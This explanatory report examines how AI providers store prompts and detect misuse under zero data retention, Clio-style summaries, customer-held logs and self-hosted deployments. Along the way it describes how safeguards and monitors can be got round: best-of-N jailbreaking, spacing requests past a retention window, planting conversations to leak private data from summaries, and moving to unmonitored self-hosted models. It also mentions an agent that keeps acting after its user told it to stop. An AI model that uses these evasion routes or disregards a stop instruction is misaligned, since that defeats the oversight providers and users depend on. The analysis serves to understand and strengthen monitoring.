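The table shows how long each provider may keep prompts and responses. It leaves out caches and features that need to store content. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the periods for its ordinary models. Google's figures for Google Cloud cover its own models except one specialised version of Gemini 4. Most of these rules are undated, though the Google Cloud and AWS rules name models from 2026.

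| Service | Ordinary requests | Flagged requests | How a customer can reduce storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, bought directly | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, with approval |
| Anthropic, bought directly | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | ZDR, with approval |
| Google's Gemini API, bought directly | 55 days | 55 days | No opt-out in the usage policies |
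| Google Cloud | None | Prompts for up to 90 days | Automatic under a Master Agreement; others can ask for an exception |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | No period given | No period given | Modified abuse monitoring, with approval |
| Amazon Bedrock | None for most models | Up to 30 days for most OpenAI models | ZDR on request |

Anthropic's strongest models are an exception. Since 9 June 2026, it has required data from these models to be stored for 30 days on every platform, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

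For its ordinary models, Anthropic promises to delete prompts and responses within 30 days when they are sent through its API, the connection that customers' software uses. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that, for these models, the company does not retain conversation content by default. Both can be true if 30 days is an upper limit, but a cautious customer would plan for the full 30.

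If a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. For the last five of those years, Anthropic could know that a classifier had flagged the agency but be unable to read the conversation to check whether the classifier was right.

Google Cloud does not encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with customer-managed keys. Even if the agency held the key to its own archive, it could not use that key to block Google's access to logged prompts that contain passages from the archive. Google mentions logging only the prompts for flagged requests to most of its own models, so a reviewer might see the analyst's question but not the answer.

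The providers offer their exemptions mainly to customers they know well. By default, Google exempts customers from prompt logging if they have a Master Agreement, a contract that large organisations typically sign. Microsoft accepts applications for modified monitoring only from customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and may apply stricter conditions to some advanced models. A large police force is more likely to qualify than a student with a credit card, although it could do far more harm with a surveillance system. The provider's account team may know more about the police force from meetings and emails, as Microsoft's did about Unit 8200.

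### Who sees the request when a cloud company sells the model?

AWS and Google Cloud each sell Claude in two versions. AWS handles the customer's data on Bedrock, while Anthropic handles it on Claude Platform on AWS, under the same retention rules as for direct customers. Google manages one of the Google Cloud versions and Anthropic manages the other. Two departments of the agency could therefore both use Claude on AWS, and Anthropic might be able to check the prompts of only one of them.

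The companies' accounts do not always match. For Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud, Google requires customers to let it share prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic says the stored data stays in Google's cloud. Anthropic may be able to examine the data there, since Google also says that developers use automated tools to analyse the logs of some advanced models. But customers who read both accounts would not know whether Anthropic's staff could see their prompts.

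A model developer without access to customers' prompts may still receive statistics about misuse. An earlier version of AWS's abuse detection rules allowed AWS to share anonymised results from its classifiers with the developers of the models it sells. A developer could learn from these results that misuse of its model was rising on Bedrock, but not which customer was responsible.

A product built on a model can also hide its users from both the host and the developer. Suppose an integrator sells a call-search program to forty police forces and sends all their requests through one account. The provider sees one customer with a lot of traffic. The program may also turn an analyst's search into a plain instruction to summarise some text, without passing on the reason for the search. If the provider suspends the account because of one force, the other thirty-nine lose the service too.

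Some tools help customers identify which of their users make harmful requests. Microsoft lets Azure customers keep a database that identifies each user by number and counts their harmful requests by category. The customer controls this database. Anthropic lets customers submit profiles of their own customers, without prompts or responses. In both cases the provider depends on its customer to report users, and the customer would lose money if it reported a large client.

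### What can a provider still do under zero data retention?

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider can still run classifiers on each prompt, block the prompt, and suspend the account. It also keeps its billing records. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers, and it may keep their flagged prompts and responses for up to two years, as it does for other customers. OpenAI's exemption covers only customer content, so OpenAI seems free to keep the labels its classifiers produce.

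Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring ends the storage and human review of prompts, but AI models may still check them as they arrive. If those checks suggest severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review to avoid further limits. Customers can check an Azure setting to see whether storage is off, but they have to trust Microsoft to report it correctly.

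Microsoft warns that without human review, "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate", but does not say by how much. A reviewer can use context that a classifier may miss, for example to tell a novelist's questions about wiretapping from those of someone planning to do it. Without a reviewer, Microsoft has to act on the automated result alone or ask the customer for an explanation.

Under ZDR, a provider mainly loses the ability to investigate later. Suppose a journalist reports in December that the agency used a model in August to track the lawyer. If the agency had ZDR, the provider would have only the bills and perhaps some classifier labels, unless a classifier had flagged the searches and the provider had kept them. But even under OpenAI's default settings, the August prompts would normally be gone, because they are kept for 30 days. That is long enough to investigate misuse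 that comes to light quickly, but the Israeli surveillance reported by the Guardian had begun about three years earlier.

The provider also loses the ability to compare requests. Fifty searches that each look like ordinary police work might together show that the agency was following the lawyer's whole family. A program with access to all fifty could detect the repeated surname, but the classifier results would not reveal the pattern if no single search looked suspicious.

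Customers have good reasons to want zero data retention. A prompt the provider never stored cannot leak in a breach, and a court cannot order the provider to hand it over. For a law firm or a hospital, this protection may matter more than helping the provider find other customers' misuse.

### Summaries of conversations that nobody reads

A provider that stores conversations has far too many for people to read. Anthropic therefore built Clio, a system that uses AI models to summarise how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

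1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. A request for help with a letter to a hospital in Leeds might become "help writing a complaint".
2. A program converts the descriptions into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings.
3. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts or contain too few conversations.
4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a summary, again without private details.
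5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. A model sorts the groups into broader categories, which an analyst can browse on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it sorted them into the right categories with 94% accuracy. They also ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the resulting groups. They estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, cheap enough for a provider to run Clio often.

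Anthropic also used Clio to find misuse. Clio identified a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but staff investigated and found a network of automated accounts that produced spam. In another group, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get Claude to take part in sexual role-play. Anthropic removed both networks and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude without permission.

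Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity the company later removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbade as well. Anthropic has also used Clio to find gaps in its classifiers, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Anthropic has to drop some of Clio's privacy protections to catch rule-breakers. In these safety runs, it keeps small groups and summaries that contain private information, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. If a group looks suspicious, designated staff may read flagged conversations. When Anthropic tells business customers that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses an individual customer, it is describing Clio's use for studying general trends, not these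 safety runs.

In an ordinary run, the agency's searches would come from one account, so they would probably be dropped with the other small groups. Tamkin and colleagues also left business customers out of their published results. A safety run could show the agency's searches and identify its account, since Anthropic includes some API traffic in these runs. But Anthropic excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations with ZDR, so approval for ZDR could keep the agency out of both kinds of run.

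Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio can miss a single case of extreme misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also can't determine a user's intentions, and a run that finds no misuse doesn't prove there was none. For these reasons, Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically on the basis of Clio's groups alone.

The privacy protections in an ordinary run can also fail. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations. It showed that an outsider who added specially written conversations to the data could sometimes make the published summaries reveal private facts about another user. The final automated check for private information did not reliably catch this.

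Anthropic questioned how feasible such an attack would be, but acknowledged the risk and described improvements it was exploring. It has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and reports that three outside research institutions used it in spring 2026 to run their own studies of how people use Claude. Outside auditors of that programme could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors did not consider attackers who plant conversations, and that publishing more summaries gives attackers more reason to try.

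They favour systems with a mathematical guarantee. One is *Urania* (2025), which Google has used to study conversations with its own models. (Kairouz works at Google.) It groups conversations much as Clio does, but its summaries draw only on keywords that several conversations share. It also adds random variation to its calculations to achieve differential privacy. In its simplest form, this means that for every possible published result:

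probability with one conversation included ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including or leaving out a conversation can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so a reader can learn very little about that conversation from the result.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) examines what people ask Google's image generator to make. Google's researchers used Urania to group the conversations and answer multiple-choice questions about each one. They received summaries of the groups and combined results for the questions, but could not look at individual images or conversations.

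The guarantee covers a single conversation, but many people have more than one. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that *Urania* leaves protecting a user's whole history to future work. In the simple version above, if someone had 50 conversations and ε were 0.1, including all of them could make a result up to e^5 (about 148) times more likely.

A provider could not use such a system to catch the agency, because the protection that hides a patient's conversation from researchers would also hide an analyst's search. At most, the provider might learn that searches for named people were becoming more common among its customers. It would then have to find the accounts responsible from records without that protection.

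## Can a provider detect misuse across many requests without holding the data?

A provider can detect some misuse only by comparing requests sent days apart or from several accounts. Someone has to keep the earlier requests until the later ones arrive, and until 2026 that was normally the provider. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced systems in which the customer can keep the record and the provider's software searches it.

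### Why compare requests?

Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose a classifier stops 99.5% of such attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%

The provider could still catch this attacker by counting the blocked prompts. It would need only the classifier's labels, which it may be able to keep even under zero data retention (ZDR).

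Counting doesn't reveal misuse if each request looks harmless on its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each resemble ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. To find the attack, software has to compare the contents of the requests, or at least summaries of them.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can cause the same problem without an attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that continues to act after the user has told it to stop. A program that checks those later actions without the user's instruction may classify them as normal.

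In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Providers and their customers disagree about how much it must retain, where to store it and who may read it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and responses for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, to be stored for 30 days. The first were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, which is on general sale. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both, most recently on 9 November.

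The rule changed little for most customers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. It affected organisations with ZDR, which had to accept storage or stay with older models. If the agency that searches phone calls had ZDR and bought Claude directly, it could turn on storage in one workspace (a separate area of its account) and keep ZDR in the others. If it bought Claude through Azure, it would need a separate subscription.

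Anthropic's automated systems examine the stored text, which by default no employee can read. If the systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time one does. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive an access log.

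Stored text stays in AWS when a customer uses Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic handles it when the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS. A warning that retained data will leave AWS's control could therefore be right for Claude Platform on AWS but wrong for Bedrock, even though both appear on an AWS bill.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that detection requires 30 days. An attacker who knew the limit could also work around it by sending one part of a plan every two weeks, so that a 30-day record never held more than three parts.

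### Why regulated customers objected

A bank that let Anthropic store its prompts would have another supplier holding sensitive data. Anthropic says customers told it they would then have to notify their own clients, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some customers also work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers may lack the training and clearance that the customers' own staff already have to read it.

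CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because data storage would break privacy rules, including the GDPR. This overstates the law, because the GDPR lets a processor store personal data on the customer's instructions. But a law firm may have promised its clients more protection than the GDPR requires.

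The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI models reason, had a different concern. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the weeks when both companies announced their plans, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business to rivals without a similar one.

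Customers had also recently seen a court stop a provider from deleting data on schedule. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, the court ordered OpenAI to keep content from consumer ChatGPT and the OpenAI API indefinitely. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that its obligations under the order ended on 26 September 2025, although the newspaper was still demanding a specific set of data from the previous months. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had never kept their data.

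### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed a different approach on 19 August 2026. It said it would continue to offer ZDR for its most capable models and add a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. If the agency used it with ZDR, a search would go through these steps:

1. The agency sends its prompt, and OpenAI's existing safety systems check that request on its own, as they do under ordinary ZDR.
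2. The prompt and response go into storage that the agency controls.
3. OpenAI's automated systems examine the stored requests together.
4. If they find a risk, the agency receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of the alert and its severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to restrict or suspend the agency's use.
6. The agency can investigate in its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

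OpenAI said it was also developing a version in which it would store the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Its employees would have no copy of the keys. OpenAI's exception for suspected child sexual abuse material applies to both versions.

OpenAI now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing among its data controls. To use it, customers have to set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. The list also includes two arrangements that OpenAI can impose, for particular models, on customers approved for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing beforehand.

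Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Automated systems can examine the logs, but people may read them only if the law requires it. The logs may contain flagged content and a sample of other requests. OpenAI does not say that it must suspect a customer of anything before imposing this arrangement. It also does not say who holds the encryption keys, so it is unclear whether Private Retention is the version with customer-controlled keys that it described in August. A separate feature lets customers bring their own keys, but OpenAI describes it as covering content it stores to make its services work, and does not mention safety logs.

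Safety Retention is the exception to ZDR under which OpenAI employees may read flagged content to investigate or prevent severe risks. None of OpenAI's other arrangements for these customers is designed to let anyone at the company read suspicious text.

Neither arrangement would have much effect on the agency's recordings, because OpenAI's transcription service is ineligible for both. OpenAI could keep the text of the transcripts only when the agency gave them to a language model to search.

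### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Bloomberg reported the day after OpenAI's preview that Anthropic planned to soften its 30-day rule from June. Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It had commercial reasons to give way. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the company earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public. The 30-day rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

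Anthropic says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of a group that represents large banks' security chiefs worked on who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review may see, and when a person may look. Help Net Security points out that these customers chose to take part and do not represent the whole market.

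With EFS, the agency could keep its prompts and responses in its own account at AWS, Microsoft or Google. It would control the encryption keys, decide who has access and keep the access log. Anthropic's automated systems would examine a "rolling window" of recent traffic, in which new requests replace old ones. They would look for stolen or leaked account passwords and keys, and for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. Flags would go directly to the agency, whose staff would review them.

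Customers can choose separately whether to store the data themselves, whether to control the keys and whether to have a fully automated review. An agency that chose only to store the data itself would presumably still allow Anthropic's reviewers to read flagged text. EFS is free, but the agency would pay its cloud host for storing the data, reading it and moving it out.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that customers will still have to keep the data for 30 days. The announcement does not specify how much of that period the software examines at once. Help Net Security notes that customers need this figure to work out what an attacker could hide by spacing out requests.

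The table compares the arrangements. The EFS row assumes that the customer has chosen all three options.

| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | Who controls the keys | Who at the provider may read it | What the provider learns from a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day storage | With Anthropic or the cloud host | The provider, unless the customer adds its own | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag | The flagged text, where its staff review it |
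| EFS | Customer's cloud account | Customer | Nobody | Not stated |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage | Customer | Nobody | Category and severity |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | With OpenAI | Not stated | Nobody, unless the law requires it | Probably category and severity |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI | Not stated | Reviewers, after a flag | The flagged text |

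### How far have the companies got?

OpenAI published a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing on 22 September, according to the references in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026). On its data controls page, OpenAI refers customers to an appendix of the white paper for details of Private Retention, and to a separate guide for setting up the version with ZDR. The system has therefore moved beyond the preview, though the page doesn't include the number of customers.

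Anthropic's paper on its Trust Center covers the June rule, including the threats to stored data and the controls that protect it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found few technical details about EFS when Anthropic announced it, and no independent audit of either company's design.

EFS still appears to be at an early stage. Anthropic's description of its Covered Models, which it updated after releasing Fable 5.2 in November, says that EFS "will roll out in phases beginning in Fall 2026". *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic's application page for customers, describes the rollout as under way and gives that fall as the target for broad availability. Anthropic checks each applicant's eligibility, and applying does not guarantee access.

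In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for their internal business software. Anthropic notifies some of the organisations that qualify, and others can apply. Some companies that build products on Claude may also extend the option to their business customers. Anthropic still applies its usage policy, live classifiers and enforcement systems to all this traffic, and it can withdraw the option, including in response to misuse.

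The temporary option leaves a gap in Anthropic's monitoring. In June, Anthropic argued that it could not detect some serious attacks without comparing stored requests. Until a customer moves from temporary ZDR to EFS, Anthropic probably cannot make that comparison for requests that its live classifiers let through. It appears to have accepted this risk to keep the business of customers it considers trustworthy.

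### Staff who cannot read the text, and software that can

OpenAI promises that its personnel will not have access to customers' content under Private Safety Processing. This is narrower than promising that its systems cannot read the content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that the provider's software has to decrypt the text to look for misuse, wherever the text is stored. If the agency controls the key, it can deny the software access, but the monitoring would then stop.

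The agency therefore has to know what the software does with the text after reading it. A program that sends OpenAI a category and a severity level reveals very little with each alert. If there were 20 categories and five severity levels, an alert could take 100 values, which is less than 7 bits of information, or about as much as one typed character.

How much an alert reveals depends partly on how the provider defines its categories. OpenAI would learn little about a bank's business from an alert labeled "possible cyberattack", but it would learn a good deal about an agency from one labeled "repeated searches for a journalist". The number and timing of alerts could reveal more, and a provider could add narrower categories in a software update. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its specific criteria for unsafe use when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared.

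It also matters where the software runs and who controls it. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described EFS as monitoring "done via automated systems we provide to you", which might mean the software runs in the customer's cloud. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic "operates the detection". Anthropic's announcement mentions fees for moving data out of the customer's cloud, so in some cases the text may leave the customer's account for analysis. If it does, the customer has to trust Anthropic not to keep a copy.

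Remote attestation could let the customer confirm which program is running, but someone would still have to examine that program. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure, argues that technical controls can offer stronger guarantees than a policy alone, and that outsiders can audit them. Gogia considers the design of Private Safety Processing entirely feasible and expects verifying it to be the hard part.

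Researchers are also working on checks in which the provider's software never receives readable text. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for AI agents that use online services. Before the agent sends an email or opens a database, a trusted program on the operator's side converts the planned action and its context into numbers and encrypts them. An outside company runs its safety check on the encrypted numbers. A trusted program then decides whether the agent may go ahead.

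Luo and colleagues tested their system, SealCall, on 1,252 cases from public data. Its mean F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous actions it caught with the share of its alarms that were right, was 0.84 out of 1. If those two shares were equal, it would miss 16 of every 100 dangerous actions, and 16 of every 100 alarms would be false. SealCall's check made the same decisions on encrypted and readable data in every case they measured, so the encryption did not cause the mistakes.

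This would suit an honest company that wants an outside check on its agents without exposing its data. It would not by itself let a provider police a dishonest customer, because the customer's side receives the result and decides how to respond. Private Safety Processing gives up some of that secrecy so that OpenAI receives an alert it can act on.

CX Today reports that Anthropic described EFS as giving customers "complete privacy", the same as ZDR. That may be nearly true for a customer worried about Anthropic's employees seeing its data. But EFS requires a stored copy of the text, which a thief could steal or a court could demand, while ordinary ZDR doesn't require either side to keep the text for monitoring. Neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs held by its customer.

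### A stolen key

Suppose a criminal steals the key that the agency's software uses to reach a model, and uses the model for a week to write malicious code. Each request arrives with valid credentials and may look like ordinary programming. A system that stores a profile of the agency's usual behaviour could detect that an account normally used to summarise Arabic phone calls was now being used at night to ask about weaknesses in bank software.

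The alert should go to the agency, which can ask its staff whether they sent the requests, cancel the key and look for the break-in. The agency also wants to stop the thief, who is running up its bill. EFS sends the agency the flag, and Private Safety Processing sends it the full alert. The agency gets this protection without having to give the provider its text.

But the agency would need someone to read the alerts, since EFS leaves that job to the customer, according to Help Net Security. A large bank has a security team on duty all night, but a small agency may not open a Friday evening alert until Monday. In the meantime, OpenAI would have the alert's category and severity and could block the account. Anthropic has not said whether it will also receive EFS flags, so it may have to rely on its live classifiers to stop the thief over the weekend.

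With customer-held storage, a thief who also gained control of the agency's cloud account might be able to read the alerts or delete the record of their own requests. The agency could reduce this risk by keeping the logs in a separate account with different administrators. With Anthropic's original 30-day storage, someone who broke into the agency's cloud could not have accessed Anthropic's copy.

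### A rogue employee

An analyst at the agency might use the search system to track a former partner. The searches would come from the right building during working hours, and the analyst is allowed to look up names. The provider cannot tell from the text of the searches whether the former partner is a suspect in an approved investigation. A supervisor with access to the agency's case files could find out in minutes.

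Sending the alert to the customer therefore makes sense here too. The supervisor can read the prompts, question the analyst and compare the searches with the analyst's assigned cases. Many companies already monitor their staff this way, and Anthropic says they now want help monitoring AI agents too.

But the software may never raise this alert. Anthropic's examples of what EFS looks for include cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, but not tracking individuals, which its usage policy forbids. OpenAI gives broad examples, such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards. A customer that wants to catch an employee who stalks people may have to run its own checks on the stored text.

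The alert must also reach someone other than the person misusing the service. If the analyst administers the agency's Claude account, they may receive the flag about their own searches. A provider that learned only the category and severity of a serious alert could ask the agency to confirm that a second person had reviewed it. Neither company's announcement includes such a step.

### A customer that is itself the wrongdoer

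Now suppose the agency's director has ordered the analysts to track lawyers and journalists, which the provider's rules forbid. Under EFS, a flag about these searches would go to people who work for the director. They already know about the surveillance and have no reason to stop it.

The agency would also control the evidence, and could delete it or change who has access. Anthropic could detect missing or altered text without storing the text itself, by keeping a short fingerprint of each request as it arrived and later comparing the fingerprints with the agency's records. Its announcement does not mention this kind of check.

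Anthropic would still have its live classifiers, its billing records and the power to suspend the account. But a live classifier would probably allow each search, because looking up one name is normal police work. If Anthropic receives no copy of the EFS flag, it would not learn about this pattern from the system it built to find patterns.

OpenAI would be better placed if its software checked for surveillance. It would receive an alert, perhaps of high severity, and could suspend the agency without its consent. Gogia contrasts this with Anthropic's June rule, under which Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself. OpenAI instead keeps the alert and leaves the case with the customer.

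OpenAI would then have to decide what to do without seeing the searches. It could ask the agency to explain, but the agency might refuse to share any text, citing the secrecy of its investigations. An honest law firm flagged by mistake might also refuse, because its clients' documents are privileged. OpenAI could suspend both customers and harm the law firm, or suspend neither and let the surveillance continue.

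OpenAI could also move the agency to Safety Retention and have employees read whatever its classifiers flagged from then on. But the required warning would give the director time to switch to another provider or an open-weight model. The earlier searches would remain in the agency's own storage, where OpenAI could not read them without the agency's help.

Anthropic's original rule works better against this kind of customer. When Anthropic holds the text and its systems flag it, reviewers can read the searches and judge whether they break the rules, and the agency cannot delete the copy. But to review a few dishonest customers this way, Anthropic would also have to hold the text of every honest bank and hospital that used the same models. Anthropic instead decides which customers are eligible for EFS. That works only if it can recognise a dishonest customer in advance, and an established government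 department would probably look safe.

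## What can a vendor see when customers run the software or model themselves?

An agency whose director has ordered unlawful surveillance could also avoid a provider's checks by running the software where the vendor can see little or nothing of how it is used. Vendors sell products that allow this, mostly to customers who want them for legitimate reasons.

Some of these customers fear foreign legal orders. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The Act covers any provider with operations or a legal presence in the United States, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a European company with an American branch could receive such an order. AWS adds that, since it began counting in 2020, it has given the US government no content that business or government customers stored outside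 the country. PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns* points out that switching to another large American provider would not remove this risk, because all of them operate under the same law.

Other customers fear losing the service. In May 2025, AP reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US government imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court itself.

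A vendor enforces its use restrictions by cutting customers off, but a government can also order it to cut customers off for political reasons. A customer can protect itself by removing the vendor's ability to do this, but then the vendor can't cut it off for using the product for surveillance.

The table lists the main arrangements, from most vendor contact to least.

| Arrangement | What still reaches the vendor | Does anyone check prompts for abuse? | Can the vendor stop the service? |
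|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign cloud run by the vendor | The usual records, held by local staff | Yes, for some managed models | Yes |
| Vendor's software run by a local partner | Mostly what the partner reports | Depends on the partner | Mainly through the partner |
| Vendor's system on the customer's site, connected | Names, billing, usage and technical data | Microsoft describes no such check | Partly |
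| The same, air-gapped | Purchase details and what people carry out | Perhaps local filters | Only if its own staff run the system |
| Self-run model on rented chips | Bills and machine records, which go to the host | Only if the customer adds a check | The host can, the model's developer cannot |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own machines | Nothing | Only if the customer adds a check | No |

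### A sovereign cloud run by the vendor

A sovereign cloud is a service built to keep data, and often operations, under the control of one country or region. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. It has its own data centres, accounts and billing, and any customer can sign up.

In the contract for this cloud, AWS (2025) promises that only employees of its EU companies who are working in the EU will operate the service. Its staff elsewhere have no technical means of reaching customers' content or the tags, resource names and permission settings that customers create. If the agency put a suspect's name in a tag, AWS employees in Germany might be able to see it, but their colleagues in Seattle could not.

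Some information still leaves Europe. AWS's *Design approach*, written before the launch, gives the example of internal system metrics, which AWS's global teams use to plan capacity, monitor performance and keep the service secure.

AWS also appears to keep its checks on AI use in the sovereign cloud. Its documentation for that cloud includes the usual abuse detection rules for Bedrock, and the only differences AWS lists for Bedrock there concern which models and features are available. An agency that moved to the sovereign cloud would therefore be better protected from foreign governments, but hardly any better protected from AWS.

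The sovereign cloud also offers some protection against a cut-off. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* describes a cloud designed to run indefinitely without communication with the rest of the world. In exceptional cases, authorised staff in the EU can use a copy of the source code to maintain it. In the contract, AWS promises 12 months' notice before it closes the cloud, but only as much notice as it reasonably can give if it has to close it to comply with the law.

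### A cloud run by a local partner

A local company can also run the vendor's software and sell it as a service. Phillips (2026), in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, quotes the head of Proximus Luxembourg, which combines Microsoft's technology with its own sovereign cloud business. If the agency rented from a company like this, that company would be the cloud host, so it would hold the bills and machine records and could suspend the agency's service. Microsoft's customer would be the local company, and Microsoft might learn little about the agency unless that company told it.

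A vendor can still have some contact with customers who run its software themselves. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, partly through resellers. If the agency ran this system itself, the *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* would require it to get Google's written approval for its machines. The agency would also normally download the software from a location Google provides, because the reseller may not hand it over without Google's instructions. Google would therefore know that the installation existed, but not what it was for.

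A local partner may understand the agency's legal powers better than an American company would. But a police contract that is minor for Microsoft could be a large part of a small partner's income, giving it a strong reason not to ask awkward questions.

### The vendor's system in the customer's building

With Azure Local, a customer runs Microsoft's cloud software on approved hardware in its own building. Most customers keep it connected to Azure. According to Microsoft's *Azure Local FAQ*, the system sends management data to the cloud, such as resource names, usage and billing, but does not send customers' data. The agency's recordings would stay in its building, though Microsoft would learn something about them from a server name like "intercept-transcripts".

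Microsoft also installs tools that collect technical data and logs from the system, and support engineers can get read-only remote access to begin fixing a fault. Because these tools are meant for repairs, nobody would be using them to look for misuse, though an engineer might come across a sign of it.

The system must contact Azure at least once every 30 days. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analysis firm, suggests that billing alone would explain why Microsoft wants the connection. If the agency unplugged the cable, the system would lose some functions after 30 days. The agency could not create new virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a shared physical one), but existing ones, including its transcription server, would keep running.

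Other vendors manage their equipment on the customer's site more closely. AWS offers Dedicated Local Zones, which its staff operate in a data centre the customer chooses. Google can provide its Gemini models on hardware that it manages and connects to the customer's local network, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*.

Microsoft offers Foundry Local for running AI models on Azure Local. Customers must request access during the preview, and can run models from Microsoft's catalogue or their own. Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* covers access keys, identity checks and encrypted connections, but mentions no classifiers or abuse monitoring. If the agency sent a search to a GPT model in Azure's public cloud, Microsoft would filter it and count any harmful content towards the agency's abuse score. On Azure Local, the agency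 could probably run the same search on another model without Microsoft checking it.

### Cutting the connection

Since February 2026, customers worldwide have been able to buy a version of Azure Local that runs without a connection to Microsoft. They can add email and document-sharing software, and Microsoft supplies large AI models to customers it considers qualified.

Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* explains how to set it up. The agency would first need an Azure account and Microsoft's approval. It would then fill in a form with a name for the installation, the number of processor cores it plans to use, and whether it wants a limited connection or none. After that, it would download more than 250 gigabytes of software and a licence file of less than one kilobyte that activates the system. It would carry everything into its sealed network on a portable drive.

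From then on, the installation sends Microsoft no metadata. The agency controls what registration data it sends when it sets up the system and renews its licence. Updates come in on a drive. If something breaks, staff can read the logs before deciding whether to carry them out for Microsoft to examine.

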